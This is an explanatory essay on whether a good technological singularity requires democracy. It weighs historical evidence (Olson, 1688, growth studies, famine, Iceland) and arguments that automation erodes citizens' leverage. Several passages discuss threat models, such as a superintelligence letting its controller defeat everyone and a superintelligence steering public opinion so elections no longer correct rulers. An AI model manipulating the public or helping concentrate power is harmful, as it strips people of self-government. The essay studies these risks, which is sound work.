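# Does a good technological singularity depend on democracy? The case for democratic institutions and the case for leaving people to fend for themselves

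## What does it mean to say that a good singularity needs democracy?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human ability and then drives most of its own further progress, so that society changes very fast. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about the politics it calls for. One side holds that the singularity can go well only if elections, courts and limits on power keep working throughout. Transpolitica's *Uplifting politics*, an essay from a project for technology-minded political reform, raises a concern that predates AI, that large corporations, crime syndicates and neighbouring armies will take advantage if power is taken away from politicians. The other side would rather rely on what a person can own or do alone, and expects property rights, competition, a personal AI system or the freedom to move elsewhere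 to protect people better than an elected government would, or at least to last longer.

The two sides often talk past each other, because "democracy" and "necessary" both carry several meanings, and so do some of the technical words.

### The technical vocabulary

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), used "singularity" for the moment when technology creates minds greater than human ones, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than people at all intellectual work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Reference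 in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "singularity" for the end state, "intelligence explosion" for the process that leads there, and "recursive self-improvement" for what drives that process, a system enlarging its own capacity to improve. In the dispute over democracy, "singularity" usually covers the whole upheaval, since the political questions arise while it is under way.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, the research produces faster, more capable and more numerous AI systems, and those systems speed up research again, until frictions slow it down. Nobody knows how far the loop can run before that happens, but it has started. At the end of 2026, AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true a year earlier. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) expects them to take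 over most of the remaining research work within a few years. One political danger it lists is that compressing years of advances into months could severely erode the checks on power within and between states, companies and branches of government.

Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best people at nearly every task that matters, including strategy and research. Sanders and Casar's bill before the US Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses a less demanding definition, which covers any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The difference matters here because an AI that merely matches people competes with them for work, while one far better than any general or politician could enable whoever controls it to defeat everyone else.

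Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what that operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is aligned but mistaken. The definition leaves open who the operator is, so an AI that faithfully helps a dictator is aligned with the dictator. A complete technical solution to alignment would therefore not settle who rules. Michael Dickens, a blogger who writes on AI risk and favours a pause in frontier AI development, discusses "post-alignment" risks in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026) ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). Coups, permanent dictatorships and AI-assisted terrorism would all remain possible even if AI systems were perfectly obedient.

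Two terms describe how power might be distributed once such machines exist. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to stop any threat to its own supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine, and he adds that a singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing separate goals. In a multipolar world, several AI-equipped powers exist and none can overrule all the others. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of decentralised futures, treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with a handful of governments running nationalised AI projects somewhere in the middle. Neither end is democratic by definition, and a multipolar world could consist of five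 dictatorships that cannot conquer one another.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer change. *What is lock-in?*, which compares rival definitions, includes a looser one, under which a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. A constitution that every generation freely chooses to keep would be locked in under the looser definition but not the stricter one, because people could still drop it. Strict lock-in is the frightening kind, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how it might come about. Advanced AI could let people make binding commitments that never expire, and the constitution of a world government with no outside competitors could last for an extremely long time.

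Citizen leverage, finally, is the power people have over rulers because rulers need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley worries that modern democracy may rest on this leverage. Most people today add economic value and can stop taking part in important systems if someone threatens their political power. With AI, the powerful could need citizens less and so have less reason to respect voters.

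### Four things that "democracy" blurs

Democratic governance in the strict sense is rule by people whom voters choose, and can remove, in fair elections with a broad franchise. In everyday speech, "democracy" also includes the rule of law and civil liberties. The rule of law means that independent courts apply public rules to everyone, including rulers. Civil liberties are protected individual freedoms, such as speech, movement and property, which a majority can violate as well as a tyrant can. Since chatbots arrived, people have also spoken of "democratizing" AI, meaning that many people should have it.

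The older three usually occur together. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib defend them as a package, along with markets, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They use "democratic institutions" to mean both elections and structural devices such as the separation of powers, and they treat rights to property, contract, speech and the vote as settling how markets and democracy work in detail. This describes today's rich democracies fairly well, but it is less help in deciding which part of the package provides the protection. Deciding that requires cases where some parts exist without the others.

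Hong Kong under British rule had the rule of law and many civil liberties without democratic governance. Its residents never elected the governor, and they directly elected only part of the legislature, starting in 1991. But independent courts applied the common law and could rule against the government.

In the reverse case, a majority uses its votes against a minority. Masley imagines a town, 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, whose residents vote on everything that gets built. The Muslims ask to buy land for a mosque. Most voters believe that a mosque spreads a false religion, so it probably never gets built. The minority loses a freedom it should have had, even though the whole process can be lawful and the votes honestly counted. Swiss voters took a milder step in 2009, when they banned new minarets by referendum. Masley, who professes a nearly religious devotion to liberal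 democracy, calls the town's version "homogenizing" and contrasts it with a "pluralist" democracy, in which people with very different values share control of the government but can't force one way of life on each other.

People can have wide access to AI without elections, free speech or privacy. A one-party state could give every adult an excellent chatbot, censor its answers and keep a copy of every conversation. Residents would get help with tasks such as tax returns and mathematics homework, but they would have no more say over their rulers than before. A country can also have elections without wide access to AI. A freely elected government might own the only superintelligence in the world and let nobody else use it.

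Dickens distinguishes three possible meanings of "democratic" AI: many people have AI systems of their own, a democratic government controls a single dominant AI, or people vote on what a single AI should do. Dickens means the first, and chose the phrase "civil liberties" for the title out of a concern, following Masley, that voting on what one AI does may force everyone to live as the majority wants. In a reply to a reader of an earlier essay, *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* (2026), Dickens ranks the vote well below property and personal freedom.

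Others use "democratize" to mean nearly the opposite. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that effectively democratizing AI requires governing it democratically, above all in decisions that affect society as a whole. Elizabeth Seger of the research centre GovAI had already found four senses of the term in use, which *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* summarises: making AI easier to use, letting more people help develop it, spreading its benefits, and bringing a range of stakeholders and democratic processes into decisions about it. A company that releases a free model helps make AI easier to use but may do nothing to make decisions about it more democratic, so two people who both want "democratic AI" may want quite different laws.

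The main dispute is whether civil liberties and courts can last through a singularity unless the public can also vote its rulers out. Nearly everyone in the debate wants civil liberties, and many who would do without elections still want courts.

### Three readings of "necessary"

Most serious claims that a good singularity "needs" democracy mean that a good outcome is much less likely without it. The stricter claim, that no good outcome is possible without democracy, would be refuted by a single counterexample. Goldstein and Salib claim only that markets under democratic government will, on average, produce better results than any alternative. They illustrate the difference with invented numbers. Suppose a small group of well-meaning people could try to seize power, end democracy and steer society to half of the best value physically possible, with a 20 per cent chance of success. If failure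 is worth nothing, the expected value is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent of the maximum. Suppose also that the democratic path is certain to reach 45 per cent. Democracy is not strictly necessary in this example, because the coup might work, but giving it up would still be a terrible bet.

One reading is that democracy is needed to get through the transition safely. While AI overtakes people, whoever runs the strongest systems may be tempted to seize power, start a war or cut corners on safety, and on this reading only elected legislatures, courts and a public that can dismiss its leaders will hold them back. This would be wrong if some unelected body, such as a treaty organisation of mostly authoritarian states, could restrain the builders of AI equally well, or if elected governments turned out to be no better at restraining them than unelected ones. Even if true, it would justify democracy only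 until the transition ends.

A second answer is that people will discover mistakes after the singularity and will need democracy to correct them. Goldstein and Salib draw on an argument that goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. Voters don't have to recognise the best policy in advance. They only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the incumbents out, and the losers accept the result because they expect another chance. Goldstein and Salib think this argument gets stronger in the far future, because there will be more uncertainty about policy and a very long-lived dictator could entrench an error for longer. A critic could refute it by identifying another mechanism that removes bad rulers and reverses bad policies as dependably, or by showing that elections had stopped doing so. A commenter on Dickens's earlier essay takes the second approach, arguing that a superintelligence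 could steer public opinion to any result it liked without breaking a law, so elections would continue but no longer correct mistakes. Another reader answers that several superintelligences might police one another for manipulation.

Democracy might instead be part of what makes an outcome good, so that a rich and peaceful world without it would lack something even if nothing ever went wrong. Historical evidence cannot refute this intrinsic reading, because it is a claim about value, but a thought experiment can test it. One commenter on the same essay argues that we have rules and due process because we cannot trust governments to act properly, and that fixed rules always give the wrong result in some cases. The commenter then asks why we shouldn't let a benevolent superintelligent overlord make the right exception every time. A reader who objects that people in that world cannot dismiss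 the overlord, however kind, accepts the intrinsic reading, and one who finds nothing missing rejects it.

Neither of the main sides relies much on this. Goldstein and Salib defend liberal institutions as the best means to social welfare. Dickens considers liberal democracy better than totalitarianism but ultimately wants a truly good form of government that nobody has yet worked out, and so regards locking in democracy as a dilemma. They disagree about democracy's role in getting through the singularity safely and in correcting errors, and evidence can bear on both questions.

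### The alternatives

An everyone-for-themselves arrangement is any order in which people rely on their own property, contracts, AI systems or ability to leave, rather than on a shared elected government. Despite the name, such arrangements still have rules, and somebody has to enforce them.

| Arrangement | What a person relies on | Who enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Property under a shared law | Ownership of land, shares or machines, and contracts that hold | Courts and police that answer to no electorate, or AI systems that do their work |
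| A personal AI for each person | An AI aligned with its owner, which bargains for the owner and defends the owner's interests | The personal AIs, by keeping each other in check; Dickens adds an international agreement with monitoring of chips and a remote off-switch for data centres |
| Exit to a jurisdiction of one's choice | The freedom to move, with one's belongings, to a place with better rules | Each jurisdiction within its own borders, and some treaty or balance of power that keeps the borders open |

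The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known advocate of the property arrangement. He supports it because he thinks sharing laws with AI matters more than sharing values with it. Goldstein and Salib believe in property as firmly as Hanson does, but want an elected government to tax it, regulate it and break up monopolies.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the most concrete picture of personal AI. Each person's system would constantly look for worthwhile deals and negotiate terms with other people's systems. If the systems could read one another's code, each could check beforehand whether the other would honor a deal, so some agreements that now depend on courts might need less enforcement. Dickens sketches a gradual way to spread such systems but still thinks the scheme would require binding limits on how fast anyone may build better ones.

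Exit requires somewhere else to go. Bostrom observes that in a world of many states, people can emigrate from a badly run one, rivals can overtake it, and its neighbours' example can inspire reform. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, so exit requires either a multipolar world or a singleton that deliberately maintains different societies within it.

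## What does the historical record say democracy and law do for people?

Both sides of this dispute appeal to history, and one of the most useful theories for sorting the evidence comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson started from the Chinese warlords of the 1920s, who conquered territory, taxed the inhabitants heavily and kept much of the money. Most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently still preferred him to the robber gangs he fought. Olson set out to explain why anyone would prefer a ruler who taxes them heavily year after year to bandits who rob them and move on.

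### Bandits, kings and majorities

A roving bandit takes whatever he can carry. People who expect to lose everything produce very little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by taking only part of what his subjects earn, because they then have a reason to earn more. He will even pay for roads or flood defences if they raise his tax revenue by more than they cost. Olson says such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the territory, and compares him to a rancher who waters his cattle.

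A simple example shows the limit of this interest. Suppose a country's output is 100(1 − t), where t is the tax rate. Output is 100 if the ruler takes nothing and zero if he takes everything, because then nobody works. Tax revenue is 100t(1 − t), which is highest when t is 50 per cent, so an autocrat who wants as much money as possible sets that rate. Output falls to 50, of which he takes 25 and his subjects keep 25.

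If an equally selfish majority of the people rules instead, it keeps all the tax and also earns a share s of the country's market income. Its total income at tax rate t is 100(1 − t)[t + s(1 − t)]. The tax rate that maximizes this income is (1 − 2s)/(2 − 2s), which falls to zero when s reaches one half.

| Who rules | Tax rate | Output | Rulers' income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
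| Roving bandits | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An autocrat | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A majority earning a third of market income | 25% | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| A majority earning 60% of market income | 0% | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The majority limits taxes because high taxes shrink its own wages as well as the tax base. Martin McGuire and Olson proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996) that this holds well beyond the simple example. A majority that earns market income always redistributes less than an autocrat would, and one that earns a large enough share of society's market income redistributes nothing.

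This result supports democracy without assuming that voters are kinder than kings, but it does require the people in charge to have a large stake in the whole economy. Olson points out that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity, so it can gain from a favour that costs society up to a hundred times what the lobby receives. An autocrat who collects a third of national income would stop when the last dollar he took cost society three. A democracy that lets lobbies set policy can therefore be more wasteful than a dictatorship.

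The example also leaves out much of what makes governments good or bad. It has no public goods, so the majority that sets a zero tax rate has no courts or army either. In the full model, the majority would tax itself to pay for them. The example also leaves out cruelty. The economist Tyler Cowen objects, in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), that Olson treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximising firm, and cites Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Majorities also have motives other than money, and the voters who refused to allow a mosque in Masley's imaginary town could do so even at a tax rate of zero.

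The most serious omission is how long the autocrat expects to rule. Suppose a factory is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax. An autocrat who expects to rule for another ten years would collect only 50 in tax, so he gains more by seizing the factory now. An autocrat who expects his family to rule forever has good reason to leave it alone, which is why Olson thinks that subjects who wished the king a long life may well have meant it. But the factory's owner can't be sure which kind of ruler he has. The autocrat can promise never to confiscate anything, but no judge can make him keep the promise, because an autocrat is by definition a ruler no judge can overrule. Olson concludes that property is secure across generations only in secure democracies, because secure property and secure democracy depend on the same independent courts and respect for law.

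### Property after 1688

England is the standard test of that conclusion. The Stuart kings had extracted forced loans, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments to his creditors. Parliament deposed his brother James in the revolution of 1688–89 and put William and Mary on the throne. According to Olson, none of the victorious factions was strong enough to rule alone, so the best each could get was a parliament that included all of them, with independent judges and a Bill of Rights.

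Douglass North and Barry Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), looked for the effects of England's 1688 revolution in the government's borrowing. If lenders believed that Parliament would now stop the Crown from defaulting, we would expect them to lend more and charge less interest. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on it fell from about 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent in the 1730s.

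The economic historian Gregory Clark replied in 1996 that private property had been secure long before the revolution. If the revolution had made investment safer, the returns investors demanded on land and other private assets should have dropped, but Clark found no such drop. North and Weingast therefore have a good case that Parliament made the Crown a more reliable borrower, but a weaker case that it made everyone's property safe.

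Either way, it is odd evidence for democracy. Only a small minority of adults could vote in 1688, and full adult suffrage came 240 years later. Lenders gained a legislature of property owners and courts that the king could not easily control. Other people gained much less, and some lost a great deal. In 1698 Parliament opened the African slave trade to any English merchant who paid a duty, and the law protected the merchants' ownership of enslaved people.

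### Income per person

The best-known evidence on democracy with a broad franchise comes from comparing countries after 1960. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent in the long run, equivalent to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year for 25 years.

Dictatorships tend to fall during economic crises, so a new democracy usually starts out in a slump. Comparing income before and after the transition could therefore make democracy look responsible for the slump or for the natural recovery. In the working-paper version of their study, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2014) used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. They compared each country with itself over time, removed shocks common to the whole world in a given year,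 and controlled for income in the previous four years. On their preferred estimate, democracy adds about 0.8 per cent to income in the first year. About 96 per cent of any gain carries over into the next year, so the yearly additions accumulate towards a long-run gain of 0.8/(1 − 0.96), or about 21 per cent with unrounded figures. Other ways of estimating the same equation gave between 16 and 25 per cent.

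They also used the regional waves in which democracy spreads, such as the one in Latin America in the 1980s, to isolate political changes that a country's own economy had not caused. This gave similar or somewhat larger effects. Daron Acemoglu told MIT News that after five or six years new democracies are not appreciably richer than countries that stayed undemocratic, and that the 20 per cent gap takes about 25 years to open.

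When Acemoglu and colleagues separated the components of democracy in the working paper, civil liberties mattered somewhat more for income than political rights did. They caution that the components are harder to measure than democracy as a whole, so the result offers only weak support to those who care more about freedom than about voting.

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment*, the economist Markus Eberhardt showed that the 20 per cent estimate is sensitive to dropping a small number of observations. When he let the effect differ between countries, he still found a robust gain, but only about half as large. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) relaxes the assumption that worldwide growth lifts every country to the same degree. The estimated effect of democracy then stays positive but shrinks, and is at best marginally distinguishable from zero. In *What Can We Learn about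 the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, Doucette (2025) used simulations to test whether cross-national studies can detect democracy's effects. More than 1,100 such studies have come out since 2000, and those that follow countries over time have enough data to detect only very strong effects. A null result from one of these is therefore weak evidence that democracy has no effect, and a positive result probably overstates the effect's size.

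In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) applied the methods of Acemoglu and colleagues to democracies, autocracies and hybrids of the two in about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024. Hybrid governments mix democratic forms with autocratic practice, for example by holding elections and then harassing the opposition. They found that countries with hybrid governments end up about 20 per cent poorer than either democracies or autocracies. If they are right, much of what looks like a gain from democracy is a gain from not having a hybrid government.

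Their explanation, which comes from McGuire and Olson, is that several factions in a hybrid compete to extract money, but none has an autocrat's stake in the whole economy and no majority restrains them. The average hybrid period in their data lasts almost 15 years, and the penalty persists in long-lasting hybrids, so the disruption of changing governments does not fully explain it. This result is worrying for anyone who hopes that democracy will still work well enough if a singularity damages it.

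Income also measures only part of how well people live. *Democracy Does Cause Happiness* (Loriente, 2025) compared people of different ages in surveys from over 110 countries and found that those with more exposure to democracy reported better health, more freedom and greater satisfaction with life. But older and younger people in the same country differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the title implies.

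### Famine

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A free press reports hunger early, and a government that ignores the reports risks losing the next election. Famine relief usually costs little compared with a national budget, so a government that wants to prevent mass starvation generally can.

The central comparison is between India and China. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule. After independence, India had droughts and food shortages but nothing on that scale. In China, Mao's Great Leap Forward produced a famine that killed around 30 million people between 1958 and 1961. Local officials reported imaginary harvests, the state collected grain based on those reports, and no newspaper or opposition party could contradict them. Mao was a clear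 example of a settled bandit, yet he wrecked his own tax base.

Critics have proposed several exceptions. Bangladesh had an elected government in 1974, when a famine killed at least tens of thousands of people and perhaps more than a million. In 2009, the political scientist Olivier Rubin examined three more: the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Hunger became severe under an elected government in all three, although people still dispute the death tolls and whether "famine" is the right word.

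Sen's defenders can answer that Bangladesh was barely a functioning democracy in 1974, and it did become a one-party state the next year. That answer is fair in this case, but if every famine is taken as proof that the democracy was not functioning, Sen's claim can never be wrong. The exceptions do little to weaken the more modest claim that the very largest famines of the past century happened where rulers could suppress the news and did not fear an election.

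Even this protection is narrow. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that every eight years the excess deaths outnumbered those in China's great famine. Indian democracy was good at preventing conspicuous disasters but much worse at preventing deaths from chronic malnutrition and disease, which received less news coverage.

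### Growth and order without free elections

Most people now live in autocracies, so there are many examples of life without democracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It comes from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions. About 74 per cent of the world's people, or six billion, live in the autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005. Only 7 per cent live in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also constrain the government effectively.

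Nord and colleagues say there could be anywhere from 74 to 95 democracies, depending on where one draws the line between democracy and autocracy. They find that democracy has fallen to its 1978 level for the average person but to its 1995 level for the average country. Much of the difference comes from the decline in a few very populous countries such as India. By either measure, a growing number of people depend on whatever protection an autocracy offers.

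People have sometimes gained a great deal under authoritarian rule. China's economy grew by around 9 per cent a year for four decades after 1978, and by the World Bank's count close to 800 million people escaped extreme poverty. South Korea industrialised under Park Chung-hee, a general who took power in a coup. Olson accepted that a poor country can grow extraordinarily fast under a strong dictator with good policies, but thought that such growth "lasts only for the ruling span of one or two dictators". China's growth has already lasted longer than that, continuing under Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao and, more slowly, under Xi Jinping.

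But no one can ensure in advance that an autocrat will govern like Deng. Mao ran the same party and state, with far worse results. Mobutu Sese Seko held power in Zaire for 32 years, long enough to count as a stationary bandit, and left the country far poorer than he found it. Autocracies have had some of the best economic records of the past century and most of the worst, which is a reason for caution when the stakes are as high as they would be in a singularity.

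Singapore is a harder case for democrats, because it has combined prosperity with predictable commercial courts since independence in 1965. V-Dem classes it as an autocracy, according to the University of Technology Sydney's article *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026), which describes autocracy as the concentration of power in one person. That description fits Singapore badly. The People's Action Party has won every general election since 1959, including 87 of 97 elected seats in 2025 with about two thirds of the vote, but it has changed prime ministers peacefully three times since independence. Singapore is therefore also an exception to the rule that governments halfway between democracy and autocracy make countries poor.

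Singapore gives investors excellent legal protection but gives critics of the government much less. Ruling-party leaders have repeatedly sued opposition politicians for defamation and won, and the state held the former opposition legislator Chia Thye Poh for more than 22 years without trial. The rule of law can protect contracts very well and still leave people poorly protected when a ruler sees them as a threat. This matters for any proposal to replace the vote with property and courts.

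Colonial Hong Kong did better on civil liberties with even less democracy, but it relied partly on Britain's democracy. The governor answered to ministers in London, who answered to an elected parliament, and until 1997 Hong Kong's final court of appeal was also in London.

Hong Kong kept its courts and free press for about two decades after the handover to China. Beijing then imposed a national security law in 2020. A year later, the newspaper *Apple Daily* closed after police arrested its executives and the authorities froze its assets. Nord and colleagues now name Hong Kong's government among the worst offenders of the past decade for increasing media censorship. Hong Kong's residents had enjoyed real freedoms for generations, but they could not vote out the people who took those freedoms away. It is doubtful that a vote would have saved those freedoms, given China's size.

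### Iceland without a king

Libertarians who want no state at all often cite medieval Iceland. From 930 until the 1260s it had laws, courts and a yearly assembly, but no king, army or police. The economist David Friedman described this system in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979). Killing or robbing someone was a private offence, which the victim or the victim's family took to court. If they won, they had to enforce the judgment themselves. A man too weak to enforce a judgment could sell his claim to someone stronger, so even the poor could threaten offenders with a lawsuit.

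Each free farmer chose one of a few dozen chieftains to represent him in legal disputes, and could switch to another if he was dissatisfied, wherever he lived. A chieftaincy was private property that its owner could sell or lend. This system of competing protectors, with the right to leave them, was very close to everyone fending for themselves. It lasted over three hundred years, longer than any modern democracy has so far.

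The Icelandic system failed because the chieftaincies were for sale. By the early thirteenth century a handful of families had acquired most of them. Farmers who disliked their chieftain could no longer switch to a rival, and the great families fought one another for control of the island. The king of Norway recruited some of the chieftains into his service. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders, tired of the fighting, agreed to pay him taxes and accept his rule.

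Friedman points out that even this civil war was mild. He estimates that the rate of killing was roughly the same as the American murder rate when he was writing. So a poor society of some tens of thousands of farmers kept reasonable order without a government. But competition among protectors had kept people safe, and nothing in the system stopped one protector from buying out another. An elected government can also fail to break up monopolies, but it has the means to try.

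### Rulers who needed people

In all these cases, the rulers needed people. Feng needed peasants to tax, William III needed lenders to pay for his wars with France, and Singapore's leaders needed skilled workers and foreign investors. Icelandic chieftains needed followers, without whom they had no more power than other farmers. This gave people some leverage even where they could not vote.

Being needed did not by itself give people political power. Olson notes that most people lived under autocrats from the beginnings of settled agriculture until about the French Revolution, and those autocrats needed farmers throughout. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Boix (2023) argues that political power depended on the kind of work employers needed. The factories of the early nineteenth century relied on cheap, unskilled labour. Labour's share of British national income fell from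 around 60 per cent in 1800 to 45 per cent by 1845, and the propertied classes thought universal suffrage would ruin them. The assembly lines of the twentieth century needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. Average annual pay in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to over $1,600 in 1924. As workers grew richer and incomes became more equal, the wealthy had less to fear from elections and were more willing to risk losing them.

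The timing fits only roughly. In Boix's own figures, 42 per cent of sovereign states had competitive elections and votes for all men just after the First World War, but the number of such states fell from 28 to 13 by 1940, while assembly lines were spreading. War and ideology clearly mattered too. Still, democracy at scale has a short history, and nearly all of it falls within a period when ordinary people's work was becoming more valuable. The tax example also starts by assuming that output depends on whether the subjects find it worthwhile to work, and it would have to change if machines did the work.

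## Can democracy last once human work is no longer needed?

In 2021 Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, published an essay called *Is Democracy a Fad?* He predicted that democracy would probably recede within the next several centuries, partly because machines would take over the work that gives ordinary people their political weight. Later writers apply the same reasoning to a much nearer future. The argument rests on citizen leverage, and it has four steps:

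1. Over the past two centuries, powerful people came to accept democracy because they gained from sharing power, or because refusing had become dangerous.
2. This was so because they needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff the government.
3. AI and robots will eventually do all of this better and more cheaply.
4. Once the powerful no longer need everyone else, nothing else will be strong enough to make them go on sharing power.

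Most of the disagreement is about the argument's last step, because elections and courts might outlast the conditions that produced them. The history also doesn't fit the argument neatly.

### Fifty centuries of states, two of democracy

Garfinkel begins by noting that democracy has been common for only about two of the fifty centuries since states appeared. Trends that have lasted a couple of centuries often reverse. Some Greek city-states were nearly democratic for a couple of hundred years but did not stay that way. Witch-hunting grew rapidly in Europe in the sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

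Garfinkel also estimated an 80 per cent chance that in a thousand years a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today, assuming that at least a million people still exist and largely govern themselves. He later lowered this to 65 per cent and admitted that he had mostly made the figure up.

A commenter accepted that most past states were undemocratic but thought it also mattered how many social trends that had already lasted two centuries went on to last much longer. Garfinkel had given examples of reversals without counting how often they happen, and the spread of Christianity and Islam has lasted well over a thousand years. Until someone does that count, the commenter would have stayed closer to even odds. Another reader pointed out that states are recent. People lived as hunter-gatherers for most of human history, and if their bands made decisions by consensus,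 as some anthropologists believe, dictatorship is the exception.

The rarity of democracy in history proves little by itself, because the forecast depends heavily on the comparison we choose. We need to know why democracy spread when it did and whether those causes will last.

### Why the powerful gave way

Garfinkel takes his explanation from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In a farming society the rich own land, which a government can easily divide among the poor, so landowners have much to fear from voters. A car factory is much harder to divide without ruining it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gain from some things voters want, such as public schools. Meanwhile, denying people the vote became more dangerous. Cities brought crowds together, mass armies trained and armed commoners, and unrest in one industry could stop production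 in several others.

Rulers could have offered lower taxes or cheaper bread without giving up power, but, like Olson's autocrat, they could not make such promises believable. Giving people the vote makes such promises much harder to break.

Full automation would reverse all this. People without jobs cannot strike, and a government with robot police has less reason to fear a crowd. The rich would also have more to lose from elections, because most voters might live on welfare payments and demand a much larger share of wealth that its owners had plainly done nothing to earn. Schools and clinics would no longer raise profits. Garfinkel compares the period between industrialisation and full automation to a small valley where conditions happen to suit democracy.

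He also describes two ways automation could help democracy. If total wealth grows enormously, the rich would give up less of what they care about by sharing it, because half of a gigantic fortune buys nearly everything the whole would. Machines that count votes and enforce the law reliably could make a democracy harder to subvert, but they could protect a dictatorship just as well.

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the historical research and puts more weight on war than on revolution as a cause of democracy. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed conscripts and taxpayers. The evidence that armed citizens frighten rulers into democracy is weaker. Libyans owned about 15 guns for every 100 people but still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi.

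Both accounts imply that a government that fights with drones has less reason to appease the public, because it needs few conscripts, whether it once feared them or depended on them. Von Knebel mentions one possible exception: autonomous weapons might become cheap enough for groups outside the government to own. Rulers would then have a reason to appease the public again, but terrorists would have the weapons too.

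Neither account explains everything. Garfinkel concedes that industrialisation does not explain why India has long been a democracy while China is still a dictatorship. Ideas, colonial history and luck must also have mattered, and the more they mattered, the less likely the loss of leverage is to end democracy.

### The advantages democracies had over their rivals

Democracies also spread because they tended to do better than autocracies. Von Knebel identifies three advantages, and thinks automation threatens each of them.

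One argument for democracy is economic. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy raises income, and free societies are also thought to innovate more. One analysis of 132 countries found that autocracies produce fewer technological advances, but other analyses found no difference. If AI systems do most of the inventing, von Knebel sees no obvious reason why they would invent more in a democracy.

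Democracies have also won a disproportionate share of their wars. They had motivated soldiers and good technology, and they chose their wars more carefully, since critics could speak up and leaders who lost a war could lose office. Automated weapons make soldiers' motivation irrelevant, and autocrats may have fewer scruples about using them.

The last advantage is information. Soviet planners could not process enough of it to run an economy from Moscow, but AI might be able to. A government that ignores privacy can also train its systems on everyone's data. Von Knebel considers this the advantage most likely to disappear.

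But if AI made autocracies as rich, inventive and well armed as democracies, democracies would lose their advantage and stop gaining ground, but they would not necessarily fall behind. Some of their strengths also do not depend on human labour. Even if every soldier is a robot, a president who has to face voters after a failed invasion has reason to be cautious about starting one.

### Votes, purchases and being needed

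In Garfinkel's argument, an elite decides to stop sharing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone deciding to take it from them.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why governments and economies serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people have explicit control: they vote, choose what to buy, go on strike and boycott companies. But they also have implicit control, because the system cannot run without them. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want your money, and you have money because somebody wants your work. A government likewise needs clerks to process its orders and soldiers to carry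 them out, and any of them may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate implicit control because we have never seen a society without it.

AI could weaken democracy through many small, sensible decisions. A company replaces its analysts with AI because its competitors have done so, a defence ministry automates because a rival country did, and a tax office automates because software costs less than clerks. Elections can continue throughout, but politicians come to rely on AI systems to draft laws that neither they nor the voters can understand.

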